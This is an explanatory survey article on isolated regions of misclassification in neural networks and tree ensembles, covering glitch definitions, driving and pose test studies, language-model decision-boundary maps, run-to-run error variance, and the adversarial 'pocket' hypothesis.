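# Isolated regions of misclassification in neural networks: what produces them, how they are found, and what they mean for reliability

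## What is an isolated region of misclassification?

An isolated region of misclassification is a small group of inputs that a machine-learned classifier gets wrong even though it gets the surrounding inputs right. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog" or tissue samples into "benign" and "malignant". Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers until the outputs match the right answers on a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so engineers can't read it to find where it fails. They test the network on examples they kept back from training, but a network that passes nearly all of those tests may still fail on a cluster of inputs that no test covered. If the network works well on everything near the cluster, tests on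 nearby inputs won't reveal it.

### Inputs as points in a space

A greyscale picture two pixels by two can be described by four numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The picture is therefore a point in a space with four coordinates, and brightening one pixel slightly moves the point slightly along one axis. A network's input space is the set of all the points it can receive. Real images have far more coordinates. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs 32 pixels square, takes 3,072 numbers. Nobody can picture a space like that, but distances, lines and planes work in it as they do in ordinary space.

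A classifier is a function f on this space. It computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score, which divides the space into decision regions. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) defines the region for a label y as the set of all inputs x for which f(x) = y. The decision boundary is the surface where the output changes from one class to another. Most points in pixel space look like television static, and the classifier labels those too, so the region for "ship" contains many images that no camera would take.

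The error set is the set of all inputs on which the network's answer differs from the correct one. This definition applies only to inputs that have a correct answer, which an image of random static does not. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by considering only disturbed versions of real photographs and assuming that the disturbance leaves the correct answer unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for faint noise but less so as the noise grows.

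A probability distribution p describes how likely different inputs are. The error rate is the probability that an input drawn from p lands in the error set E, which Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) write as μ(E) = P[x ∈ E] in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. A test set estimates this probability by counting mistakes. For example, 50 mistakes on 10,000 pictures suggest an error rate of about 0.5%. The estimate would be the same whether those mistakes were scattered across the input space or packed into one corner, so it doesn't show the shape of the error set.

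The training distribution is the distribution that the training examples came from. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the inputs that this distribution would produce. The standard example, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses, is a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night.

An adversarial example is a misclassified input made by very slightly changing a correctly classified one, usually with an optimisation program that searches for the most damaging change. Ford and colleagues use the term for any point of the error set that lies near a clean input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who drew attention to such inputs in 2013, pictured them as "pockets" in input space, but the inputs exist whether or not that picture is right.

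Many of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A function built from such units consists of linear pieces joined without gaps. It can form an isolated bump because one piece can slope upwards and the next downwards. The Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function can get. It is the largest ratio between a change in the function's output and the change in its input. If the constant is 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2.

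### Enclosed in which space?

An isolated region is a part of the error set enclosed by correctly classified inputs. Moving in any direction from a point inside it leads to correctly classified inputs before the edge of the space. An error set that fills everything on one side of a plane is not isolated, however accurate the network is on the other side, because it extends to the edge of the space.

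Taken literally, the definition also includes less interesting errors near the true boundary between two classes. If the learned boundary strays slightly from the true one and then rejoins it, the network misclassifies the inputs between them. Correctly classified inputs surround these errors, but they are borderline cases, with a different class on each side. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled visual task with training that approximated an unlimited supply of data. They found that ordinary test errors tended to be close to the true boundary and were harder for people as well, while adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. The puzzling isolated regions are those far from any true boundary, where the network misclassifies inputs even though all their neighbours belong to one class and are labelled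 correctly.

Whether correct inputs enclose a region depends on the space in which one looks. The easiest place to look is a cross-section, a line or plane cut through input space along which one can plot the network's answers. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) describes such an experiment with straight lines between pairs of correctly classified ship pictures. On 11% of the lines the network's answer changed to something other than "ship" somewhere along the way. Yet a path, sometimes made of several straight stretches, connected every pair of ships without once leaving the "ship" region. The interruptions were obstacles on the line and one could walk around them. (They were not necessarily errors either, since a blend of two ship photographs may not show a ship.)

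Errors that look enclosed by correct inputs on a cut through the input space may not be isolated in the full space, just as a driver on a bridge who sees land at both ends cannot tell from the road whether the water below is a pond or a river. If correct inputs do enclose a region in the full space, every straight line through it passes from correct classifications to errors and back. A cut on which the errors run out to the edge therefore rules out isolation.

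The choice of cut can also hide errors altogether. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. In a plane along two random directions, the spheres appeared as two circles and the decision boundary ran between them. The researchers then chose a plane through two of the worst errors an optimiser found, and in that plane the same network misclassified the entire outer circle.

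A region can also be defined in a scene-parameter space instead of pixel space. Each coordinate is then a meaningful quantity, such as an object's position or the brightness, and a program generates an input from each point. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) used just three numbers to generate colour road pictures of 1242 by 375 pixels, or almost 1.4 million numbers each. The three numbers set the car's sideways position, its distance and the contrast, so each possible picture corresponded to a point in a cube. The paper covered the cube evenly, with the stated aim of finding clusters of misclassified pictures and isolated corner cases that ordinary random sampling would easily miss.

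Suppose such a cluster sits in the middle of the cube of scene parameters, with correct answers on all sides. It is isolated in that space but possibly not in pixel space, where the cube is only a thin, three-dimensional sheet and the errors may well continue off it into pictures the generator cannot produce. For someone building a car, isolation in scene-parameter space is probably more useful to know about, because images on the road change with position and lighting, not one pixel at a time. But it is a weaker claim about the network than isolation in pixel space, and reports of "isolated" errors are hard to compare unless they name the space.

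### A precise definition: the glitch

Words like "pocket", "blind spot" and "corner case" don't specify how small the region must be or how abruptly the answer must change. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define both for the simplest case, where only one input feature varies. In their example, a program that screens applicants by grade rejects a student with 8.6 and another with 8.7, but accepts a third with 8.65 whose file is otherwise the same. The output changes and then changes back within a tenth of a grade point, which they call a glitch.

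Formally, take three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that agree in every feature except one, and let that feature increase from x⁻ to x to x⁺. They form an α-glitch of the function f if two conditions hold. The middle output f(x) must lie above both of its neighbours (a "hill") or below both (a "canyon"). And the change must be abrupt enough:

min( |f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)| ) / |x⁺ − x⁻| ≥ α

The magnitude of the glitch is the largest α for which this is true. In the admissions example, if rejection is 0 and acceptance is 1, both jumps are 1 and the outer grades are 0.1 apart, so the magnitude is 10.

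The definition combines two older requirements. Robustness requires that slightly different inputs receive the same answer, which the pair 8.6 and 8.65 violates. Monotonicity requires that a better grade never hurt, which the pair 8.65 and 8.7 violates. Neither violation alone implies a fault, because any program with a cut-off separates some nearly identical students, and many real relationships rise and then fall. Chandra and colleagues argue that both violations together, in a tiny interval, usually point to a fault.

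A glitch is usually, but not always, an error, because the formula that defines it does not include the correct answer. If the true value itself rises and falls within a short interval, even a perfect model has a glitch there. Glitches are still closely linked to isolated regions. When correctly classified inputs of a single class surround an error, the predicted label switches away and back along any line that passes through the error and varies one feature. But a glitch does not prove that a region is isolated, because the region may connect to others outside that line, as with any other cross-section. Chandra and colleagues leave glitches along several features at once to future work.

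They also prove that if f has Lipschitz constant L, no glitch of f has a magnitude above L/2. Suppose the outer inputs are a distance D apart and x lies a fraction λ of the way from one to the other. The output can change by at most LλD on one side of x and L(1 − λ)D on the other. The smaller of these limits is largest when x is in the middle, where it equals LD/2, and dividing by D gives L/2. A tent-shaped function with sides of slope L reaches this bound. If an admissions score had a Lipschitz constant of 2 per grade point, the score of a student between neighbours at 8.6 and 8.7 could stand out from both of theirs by at most 0.1. A steep function need not have any glitches, though. For example, eˣ gets steeper without limit but has none, because it always increases.

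### Glitches in tree ensembles

The paper's experiments use decision-tree ensembles. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests (such as whether feature 3 is at most 0.4) and returns a fixed number at the end, and an ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. The output therefore stays constant between thresholds and can jump only at them. A glitch needs two different trees with different thresholds on the same feature, so that the output jumps at one threshold and jumps back at the next.

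Chandra and colleagues tested whether glitches pick out anomalies better than plain robustness violations do. They took a published ensemble for ijcnn1, a standard dataset, and examined small neighbourhoods around 2,200 test points. An existing tool found 258 robustness violations. In 35 of them, the training examples in the neighbourhood had differing labels, so a change in the ensemble's answer was to be expected. In 137, all the nearby training examples had the same label, so the change was unexpected. The remaining 86 neighbourhoods contained no training examples. The search for glitches around the same points found 34.

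Chandra and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness violations raise many false alarms. The evidence from this model is weak, since only 14% of the violations were anticipated. One of their diabetes models provides much stronger evidence, with 389 of 392 violations anticipated. But they do not sort the glitches in the same way, and one glitch they plot goes with changes that the training data anticipated on both counts. The counts show that glitches are rarer than robustness violations. It is plausible that a larger share of glitches are real faults, but this has not yet been measured.

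In their medical example, they trained an ensemble on a public dataset to estimate from cell measurements whether a breast mass is malignant. One feature, "mean concave points", is roughly the number of dents in the cell outlines, and more dents usually mean a higher likelihood of cancer. With every other feature fixed, the model's output was 0.80 at a value of 0.05069, fell to 0.29 at 0.05259, and rose to 0.71 at 0.0539. The model would therefore classify a patient at the middle value as probably healthy, but patients with very slightly smoother or more dented cells as probably ill. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

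The appendix lists the fixed features, and one of them, the standard error of the cell radius, is set to −0.6. A standard error cannot be negative, so no real patient could produce this input. The glitch is real, but it occurs at an input that the training distribution would not produce. This fits the paper's closing conjecture, which Chandra and colleagues have not tested, that most glitches arise where training data are lacking.

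Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even when no tree is more than four questions deep. No known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The proof converts a logical formula with m clauses into an ensemble with a pair of trees for each clause. An extra feature switches on one tree of each pair at low values, the other at high values, and neither in between. A tree outputs 1 when it is switched on and its clause is true. As the extra feature increases, the ensemble's output can fall from m to 0 and return to m only if some assignment makes every clause true. A fast method for finding glitches would therefore also quickly determine whether such an assignment exists, which is a famously hard problem. Typical cases can be easier. With an off-the-shelf optimiser, Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined,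 including some with hundreds of trees.

How much of this applies to neural networks is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues chose tree ensembles because their outputs jump, and they point out that feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction only, have no such jumps. The L/2 bound places no limit on the ensembles in their experiments, because a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network does have a finite Lipschitz constant, so its scores change continuously even where its label flips. If the wrong class outscores the correct one by a margin m, and that margin has Lipschitz constant K, then the wrong class also outscores it at every input less than m/K away. Those inputs are therefore misclassified too, provided their correct class is the same, but when K is large the region they form can be far too small for a random test to hit.

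## What do such regions look like in working networks?

### Two networks on the same road

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, found a possible example of such a tiny region while testing a simulated automatic emergency brake that used an image classifier to spot cars too far away for its radar. They generated pictures of a car on a two-lane desert highway, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They spread 1,000 points evenly over the cube formed by these three parameters and gave the pictures to two networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They counted an error whenever a network failed to detect the car.

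AlexNet's errors formed a broad cluster. It usually detected a car in either lane but tended to miss one in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the training set may have had too few cars in that position. If this guess is right, adding pictures of cars in the middle of the road to the training set should shrink the cluster.

Inception-v3 classified more of the pictures correctly. One of its errors was at the point (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), although it detected the car in the sampled pictures around that point. In the misclassified picture, the car is very close to the camera, left of centre and moderately lit, which ought to make it easy to see. Dreossi and colleagues call this error a corner case and don't give a cause for it.

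It would be hard to find a cause from this evidence. AlexNet's cluster has a simple description (the car is between the lanes), which suggests where to look for an explanation. A lone error can be identified only by its coordinates, because almost anything one could say about the scene at that point is also true of the neighbouring pictures, which the network got right.

The evidence that the error is isolated is also weaker than it looks. A thousand points in a cube are roughly 0.1 apart along each axis, so a region of errors could pass between the samples and connect to others. The point is only 0.0244 from the face of the cube where the car is closest, so the region may extend to the edge of the space instead of being enclosed. The sample may have had fewer than 1,000 points, because the point's coordinates are exactly those of point 58 in a standard evenly spread set of 300 points (58/300,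 followed by the fractional parts of 58√2 and 58√3).

This was probably not Inception-v3's only error. Dreossi and colleagues built a simple map of each network's answers by interpolating between the sampled points, then checked the map on 300 random pictures. The map disagreed with AlexNet on 8.67% of them and with Inception-v3 on 17.33%, so Inception-v3's answers were harder to predict from its answers to similar pictures, even though it was the more accurate network. If Inception-v3 had missed only one of the sampled cars, its map would have predicted "car" almost everywhere. The network would then have had to miss about one random car in six, which is unlikely given only one miss in an evenly spread sample. More likely, it made a fair number of errors in scattered places.

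A second experiment in the same study shows how much finding a lone error depends on luck. The researchers trained a small network to detect cows on a simulated road, and it reached 95% accuracy on held-out pictures. They then varied the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the redness of the image, sampling the combinations in two different patterns. Both patterns revealed a cluster of errors in the same corner, but only one revealed an isolated error. Any even pattern will reveal a cluster that is wide compared with the gaps between samples. A smaller region shows up only if a sample happens to land inside it, so the number of lone errors in a plot is a poor guide to how many exist.

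Dreossi and colleagues used the picture generator from their systematic-testing study, described above, to compare two object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and give a confidence score. They generated 1,000 pictures of a Honda Civic on one countryside road. SqueezeDet, a detector designed for driving, was generally confident and accurate but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road towards the right. YOLO, a general-purpose detector, did worse as the car got further away and had a blind area on the far left. Both detectors received the same pictures, so the pictures alone can't explain where the blind spots are. The researchers warn that a proper comparison would need more cars and backgrounds. The blind spots might well move with a different car or road.

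### When the correct answers are the islands

The road pictures all showed an upright car. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) let objects take any orientation in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects that ImageNet covers and that might appear in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. A pose had six parameters, three for position and three for rotation. A graphics program drew each pose against a plain background, and Inception-v3 classified the image.

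The researchers first checked that the network could recognise the object models. On 36 ordinary upright views of each object, it was right 83% of the time, slightly better than on real ImageNet photographs. When they drew poses at random from the whole six-dimensional space, the network classified only 3.09% of them correctly for the median object. Its confident errors were spread almost evenly over the space, while its correct answers were concentrated at certain angles and at short distances from the camera, so the isolated regions were those it classified correctly.

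Alcorn and colleagues measured how wide the islands are by taking 100 correctly classified poses of each object and changing one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. They recorded the smallest change that produced an error, which was typically about 8° for pitch, 9° for roll and 10° for yaw. Moving the object sideways by two pixels was typically enough, as was changing the area of its bounding box by 5.4%. These numbers overestimate the distance to the nearest error, because 100 random values will usually miss the closest one, and because smaller changes might be enough if two parameters changed together.

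The 97% error rate is a share of the pose space, not of the scenes on a road. A driver would almost never see many of these poses, such as a distant fire truck standing on its nose, and the researchers call naming an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. But some of the poses do occur, and the researchers found photographs of overturned vehicles and other odd views on the internet and reproduced misclassified ones with their models. They also found that the network was far more accurate on ball-like objects. This is good evidence that orientation caused the errors, since a ball looks much the same from every side.

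They also report that the errors carry over to other networks. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of a selection of poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got wrong, and ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, misclassified 99.4%. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of this, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects in a separate test, so it would have failed on nearly all of the selected ones anyway. The wrong labels are better evidence that the networks have something in common. Out of a thousand possible labels, ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, and AlexNet did so in 10.1%.

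The road study and the pose study seem to describe opposite situations, perhaps mainly because the experimenters chose different parameter ranges. If Alcorn and colleagues had kept only upright objects at ordinary distances, correct answers would have filled most of the space, as their 83% figure indicates. Widening a parameter's range beyond the training distribution can leave correct answers as the isolated regions in a space of mostly errors. A claim that a network has "isolated" errors therefore needs to specify each parameter and its range.

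These maps all show networks from the 2010s, and their numbers shouldn't be applied to current systems. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) used a different design in a more recent driving study, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They collected 38 image disturbances from earlier papers, including blur, fog, noise and black patches, then kept 32 and applied each at five intensities. To set the highest intensity, they strengthened the disturbance until they could no longer make out the scene themselves, then went back one level. This matters because a missed car counts as an error only if a person could still see it.

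Tests on SegFormer, which labels every pixel of a road scene, and DAVE-2, an older network that turns a road picture into steering and throttle commands, found failures under every kind of disturbance. The tests can't show whether these failures are isolated, because they sample only a few points along separate lines, each leading away from an ordinary picture as the disturbance intensifies, and leave the space between the lines unexplored. The closest evidence they could give of an isolated error would be a network that failed at a medium intensity and recovered at a higher one.

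### What counts as a neighbour in text?

Unlike a photograph, a sentence can't change by a tiny amount. The smallest edit replaces one character, and it may leave the meaning intact or reverse it, as when "now" becomes "not". Looking for isolated errors in a language model, a program that continues or answers text, therefore requires another way to define which inputs are close together. Researchers usually choose changes whose effect on the correct answer is known.

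Paraphrase is the simplest such change, since two questions that mean the same thing have the same correct answer. Another option is to keep the wording of a problem and change its numbers. "A train travels at 60 kilometres an hour for 3 hours" then becomes a template with two coordinates, speed and time, much like a scene-parameter space, and one can calculate the correct answer at every point. One can also swap or reorder the in-context examples, which are solved examples placed in the prompt before the question. If the examples are good, this shouldn't change the answer.

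*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Romanou and colleagues from the same year that changing a prompt's wording without changing its meaning can reduce accuracy by up to 12%. Accuracy is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show whether a model fails on only one odd phrasing of a question or on half of its phrasings.

Researchers can map a language model's decision regions by putting labelled examples in its prompt. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave language models a list of number pairs, each with a label such as "Foo" or "Bar", and asked for the label of a new pair. Each pair is a point in a plane. With 128 examples in the prompt, they asked about every point on a 50 by 50 grid (2,500 queries per map) and coloured each point by the model's answer.

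Zhao and colleagues began with problems in which a straight line separates the two labels. Classical methods such as the support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two groups, drew a clean boundary, but the maps of all six language models contained scattered patches of one label inside the region of the other. The models ranged from one with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and the larger ones did not have visibly smoother maps.

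As the number of examples grew, the models got more of the 100 held-out test points right, and two models improved about as fast as the classical methods. But the maps that Zhao and colleagues drew for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, stayed fragmented from 8 examples to 256. One likely reason accuracy gave little sign of this is that the test points came from the same two groups as the examples, while the grid used for the maps covered the whole rectangle around them. Some of the patches may therefore lie in areas with no examples nearby. Calling those patches errors assumes that the separating line continues there, which is the natural reading of the problem but wasn't stated in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also judged smoothness largely by eye, so their results don't include the number or size of each model's patches.

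Shuffling the same 32 examples in the prompt also moved the patches in Llama-3-8B's predictions each time. Swapping the names "Foo" and "Bar" flipped predictions. Storing Llama-2-7B's parameters in 4 bits each instead of 8 changed its answers mainly where it had been nearly undecided. A language model that learns a task from its prompt has a different set of errors for every prompt, whereas an ordinary image classifier's errors stay the same until someone changes the network. Test results from one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to another that contains the same information.

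The irregularity does not seem to be a necessary feature of transformers, the type of network behind these language models. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on problems of this kind, and those networks produced smooth boundaries. A plausible cause is the way language models process numbers. The step from 39 to 40 is small on the grid, but it changes both digits of the text. Retraining the input layer made the maps smoother, while retraining only the output layer helped less, which fits this explanation. Retraining the middle layers helped too, however, so these results do not prove it.

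### Errors that recur and errors that come and go

A speck on one of these maps could also result from randomness in the model's output. Language models usually pick each word at random, giving likelier words a higher chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in the open models by taking the label with the higher score, but for GPT-4o they used the word it generated. Unless the randomness was switched off, some specks on its map might disappear if they ran the same prompts again.

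For such a model, an error set in the strict sense doesn't exist. Each input has a probability of error instead. Hägele and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, measured how much of a model's error recurs and how much varies from run to run. In one version of their method, y is a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for every other option, f is the list of probabilities the model gives in one run, and f̄ is the average of f over many runs. Then

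E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f̄ − f‖²

where E stands for the average over runs. The left side is the total error. The first term on the right, the squared bias, measures how far the average answer is from the correct one. The second, the variance, measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total the error-incoherence. Their main results use a different measure of distance, but they report the same pattern with this one.

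Suppose a model picks the correct option with probability p and otherwise always picks the same wrong one. The total error is 2(1 − p) and the variance is 2p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. It is 0 for a question the model always gets wrong and 0.9 for one it gets wrong one time in ten. An image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture has no variance, so all the errors described earlier in this section would score 0.

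Researchers tested several models from 2025 that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, with at least 30 runs per question. On hard science questions, the share of a model's error that varied between runs was larger for questions that drew longer reasoning. When the researchers split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning, the longer half was also much more erratic, although about equally accurate.

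Recurring errors persisted on hard questions. They increased with the length of the reasoning, though more slowly than varying errors did. Model size had mixed effects. In Qwen3, a family of open models, larger versions were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though that second trend was noisy.

On the science questions, part of the variance comes from differences between prompts rather than from randomness. The 30 runs used ten different sets of in-context examples, with three runs for each. If a model reliably fails with one set and reliably succeeds with another, the method counts that as variance, but on a map like Zhao's the failure would be a stable error at a particular prompt. Differences between prompts can't explain the whole trend, because longer runs also went with more erratic errors on programming tasks and AI safety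 questions, where the researchers reran the same prompt.

Averaging can separate recurring errors from those that vary between answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, and the bias stayed the same. The recurring error remains after a lot of averaging, and it is the closest thing a language model has to the misclassified pictures of an image classifier.

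Hägele and colleagues take their results to mean that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail unpredictably, as in an industrial accident, than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that a model can pass every standard check and give consistent answers that no longer match reality. As a criticism of the measurement, this is only partly right, because the bias term compares the average answer with the correct one and so counts a consistent error in full. But measuring bias requires knowing the correct answer, which is why the researchers measured it only on tasks with clear targets. In ordinary use, the correct answer isn't available for comparison. A user who asks the same question five times and gets the same reply may take the agreement as a good sign, but a recurring error would produce the same agreement.

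If a model gets a question wrong in all 30 runs, it may never have learned the relevant fact, in which case it will probably fail on every paraphrase too and the error is not isolated. To show that an error is isolated, one would have to ask the question and many of its neighbours many times each, and find that the model reliably gets the question wrong and its neighbours right. Zhao and colleagues tested thousands of neighbouring points but asked about each only once per map, while Hägele and colleagues asked each question many times but did not map the questions around it.

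## Are the regions really isolated, and how can they be rare yet close to most inputs?

### The pocket hypothesis

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether an image classifier that labels a picture correctly also labels nearly identical pictures correctly. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network label x + r as l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss measures how far the network's output is from l, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. For every network and picture they tried, they found a misclassified picture that looked almost the same.

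Random changes did far less damage than optimised ones. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. The researchers also tried Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them still received the right label.

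Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture is unlikely to hit. Their networks did well on test pictures even though there were errors very close to those pictures. As a possible explanation, they suggested that the errors are extremely rare but dense, like the rational numbers. A number picked at random from a line is almost certain not to be a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. They added that they didn't know how often such errors occur.

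The comparison can't be literally true of these networks, because their scores have a finite Lipschitz constant. Any picture that a network labels correctly by some margin therefore sits in a small ball without errors. But the guaranteed ball may be too small to matter. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, and multiplying their eight bounds gives about 790,000 for the whole network.

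Some of the study's own results are also hard to reconcile with small pockets. One of the MNIST classifiers was linear, so each class's score was a weighted sum of the pixel values. The region where one class outscores all the others is then convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Such a region can't surround a pocket of another class, because a line through the pocket would leave the region and re-enter it. Yet optimised changes of 0.062 made this classifier wrong on every digit, while noise of 0.1 made it wrong on only 5%. A large gap between the effects of optimised changes and noise is therefore not evidence of pockets.

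The researchers also tested whether changes optimised to fool one network would fool others. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained networks on each half, and altered the test digits by about 0.06 to fool one network at a time. The networks trained on the other half got 5.1% to 8.2% of these altered digits wrong, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% of digits altered by noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1 in the same direction, the targeted network was still wrong on every digit, and the networks trained on the other half were wrong on 22% to 50%. With noise of 0.1, the error rate was below 3%.

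The error regions continued well past the point where the optimiser stopped, although going further in the same direction should have led out of a small pocket. They also partly coincided in networks that had no training pictures in common. If the errors were accidents of training, they should have been in different places in each network, so the overlap suggests that both networks learned something similar from the digits.

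### How far do the errors extend?

If adversarial images were isolated points, most users of a network could ignore them, because only a deliberate search would reach one. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) added noise to adversarial images to test whether they are isolated. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear classifier for MNIST, a convolutional network for MNIST, and OverFeat, an ImageNet network. At each noise level, they made 100 noisy copies of every adversarial image and of its original, and recorded the labels the classifier gave them.

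Moving all the copies out of the error region took noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had created the adversarial image. The regions were therefore not isolated points, especially in OverFeat. But the original images kept their labels under much more noise than the adversarial images did. The averages also combine very different trials. When the noise was as strong as the adversarial distortion, either all 100 copies kept their label or all 100 lost it in almost every OverFeat trial.

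This test measures a region's width only in random directions. An OverFeat input has 146,523 numbers, so a random change moves the image along any one chosen direction by only about 1/383 of the change's length. Noise therefore hardly ever pushes an adversarial image straight back towards its original, and a region could pass the test even if it were very thin in that direction.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, started from a correctly classified digit and looked for as many mutually perpendicular changes as possible that each caused an error. For a fully connected MNIST network they found about 44 on average, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random changes of the same length, drawn from the space that these changes span, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional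 networks, they found only 15 such changes for the first, and 2 of these also fooled the second.

The changes had a length of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel, three times the size of those in the 2013 study. The count depends on the length allowed. Tramèr and colleagues prove a lemma which implies that if a flat boundary lies at distance d, about (ε/d)² perpendicular changes of length ε can reach it. A boundary at distance 1 would allow 25 changes of length 5 and only one of length 1, so one would expect dozens of error directions from a single flat boundary. The researchers take their count as further evidence that networks are too linear away from their training data, a proposed cause of adversarial examples. They also found that the boundaries of two networks were 0.32 apart on average in the adversarial direction, while the digits were 1.64 from the nearer one. A change that goes a little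 beyond one network's boundary will thus often cross the other's as well, as the enlarged changes did in 2013.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) mapped the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures. For each picture, they found the shortest change that reached the boundary, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They then tried 100 random directions within the space that these changes span. The distance to the boundary rose slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, with most of the increase in the first few. Less often, the boundary was much further away between two of the directions than along them.

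Their averages include only directions in which they reached the boundary before a pixel value went out of range. For ordinarily trained networks, this could be as few as 40% of directions. That is unsurprising, since half of all directions lead away from even a perfectly flat boundary.

Paiton and colleagues also found that, at every boundary point, the boundary bent towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others. The surface of a small round pocket would bulge towards the picture in every direction, so their optimiser did not find round pockets. Still, 50 directions are under 2% of the 3,072 that a CIFAR-10 picture has. The method also locates only the near side of the errors and does not measure how far they extend beyond it.

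### Islands that join up outside the cross-section

A simple network that Gilmer and colleagues studied makes it possible to see exactly how a connected region can look like separate islands. Its task was the one described above, telling a sphere of radius 1 from a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The network squares its hidden values instead of passing them through ReLU units, and its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the axes, it assigns an input z to the outer sphere if

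α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

and to the inner sphere otherwise. It makes no errors on the inner sphere as long as no α is above 1.

Suppose that α₁ and α₂ are both 1.2 and all the others are 0.8. In the plane of the first and third axes, the inner sphere appears as a circle. The network is wrong wherever z₁² exceeds 0.5, which gives two arcs on opposite sides of the circle with correct answers between them. The arcs belong to one region, although they look isolated in this cross-section, because the sum stays at 1.2 all the way round the circle through the first and second axes, and the network is wrong everywhere on that circle. A random point on the inner sphere lands in this region with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁵. If only α₁ were above 1, the arcs would belong to two separate regions, but the cross-section would look the same.

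Most studies have looked for paths that avoid correct answers, because one such path disproves isolation, whereas proving isolation requires ruling out every path. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* found such paths between ship pictures, as described above. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) claims more generally, on empirical evidence, that the regions of modern image classifiers are connected, meaning that any two inputs with the same label can be joined by a continuous path that stays in that label's region.

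Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with adversarial examples. They altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, confidently labelled it a golf ball. They then looked for a path from the altered picture to a real photograph of a golf ball along which the network stayed confident in that label. They started with the straight line between the two pictures and found the point where confidence was lowest. An optimiser moved this point at right angles to the line until confidence was high again, which gave a path of two straight pieces. They repeated the procedure on any piece where confidence still dipped.

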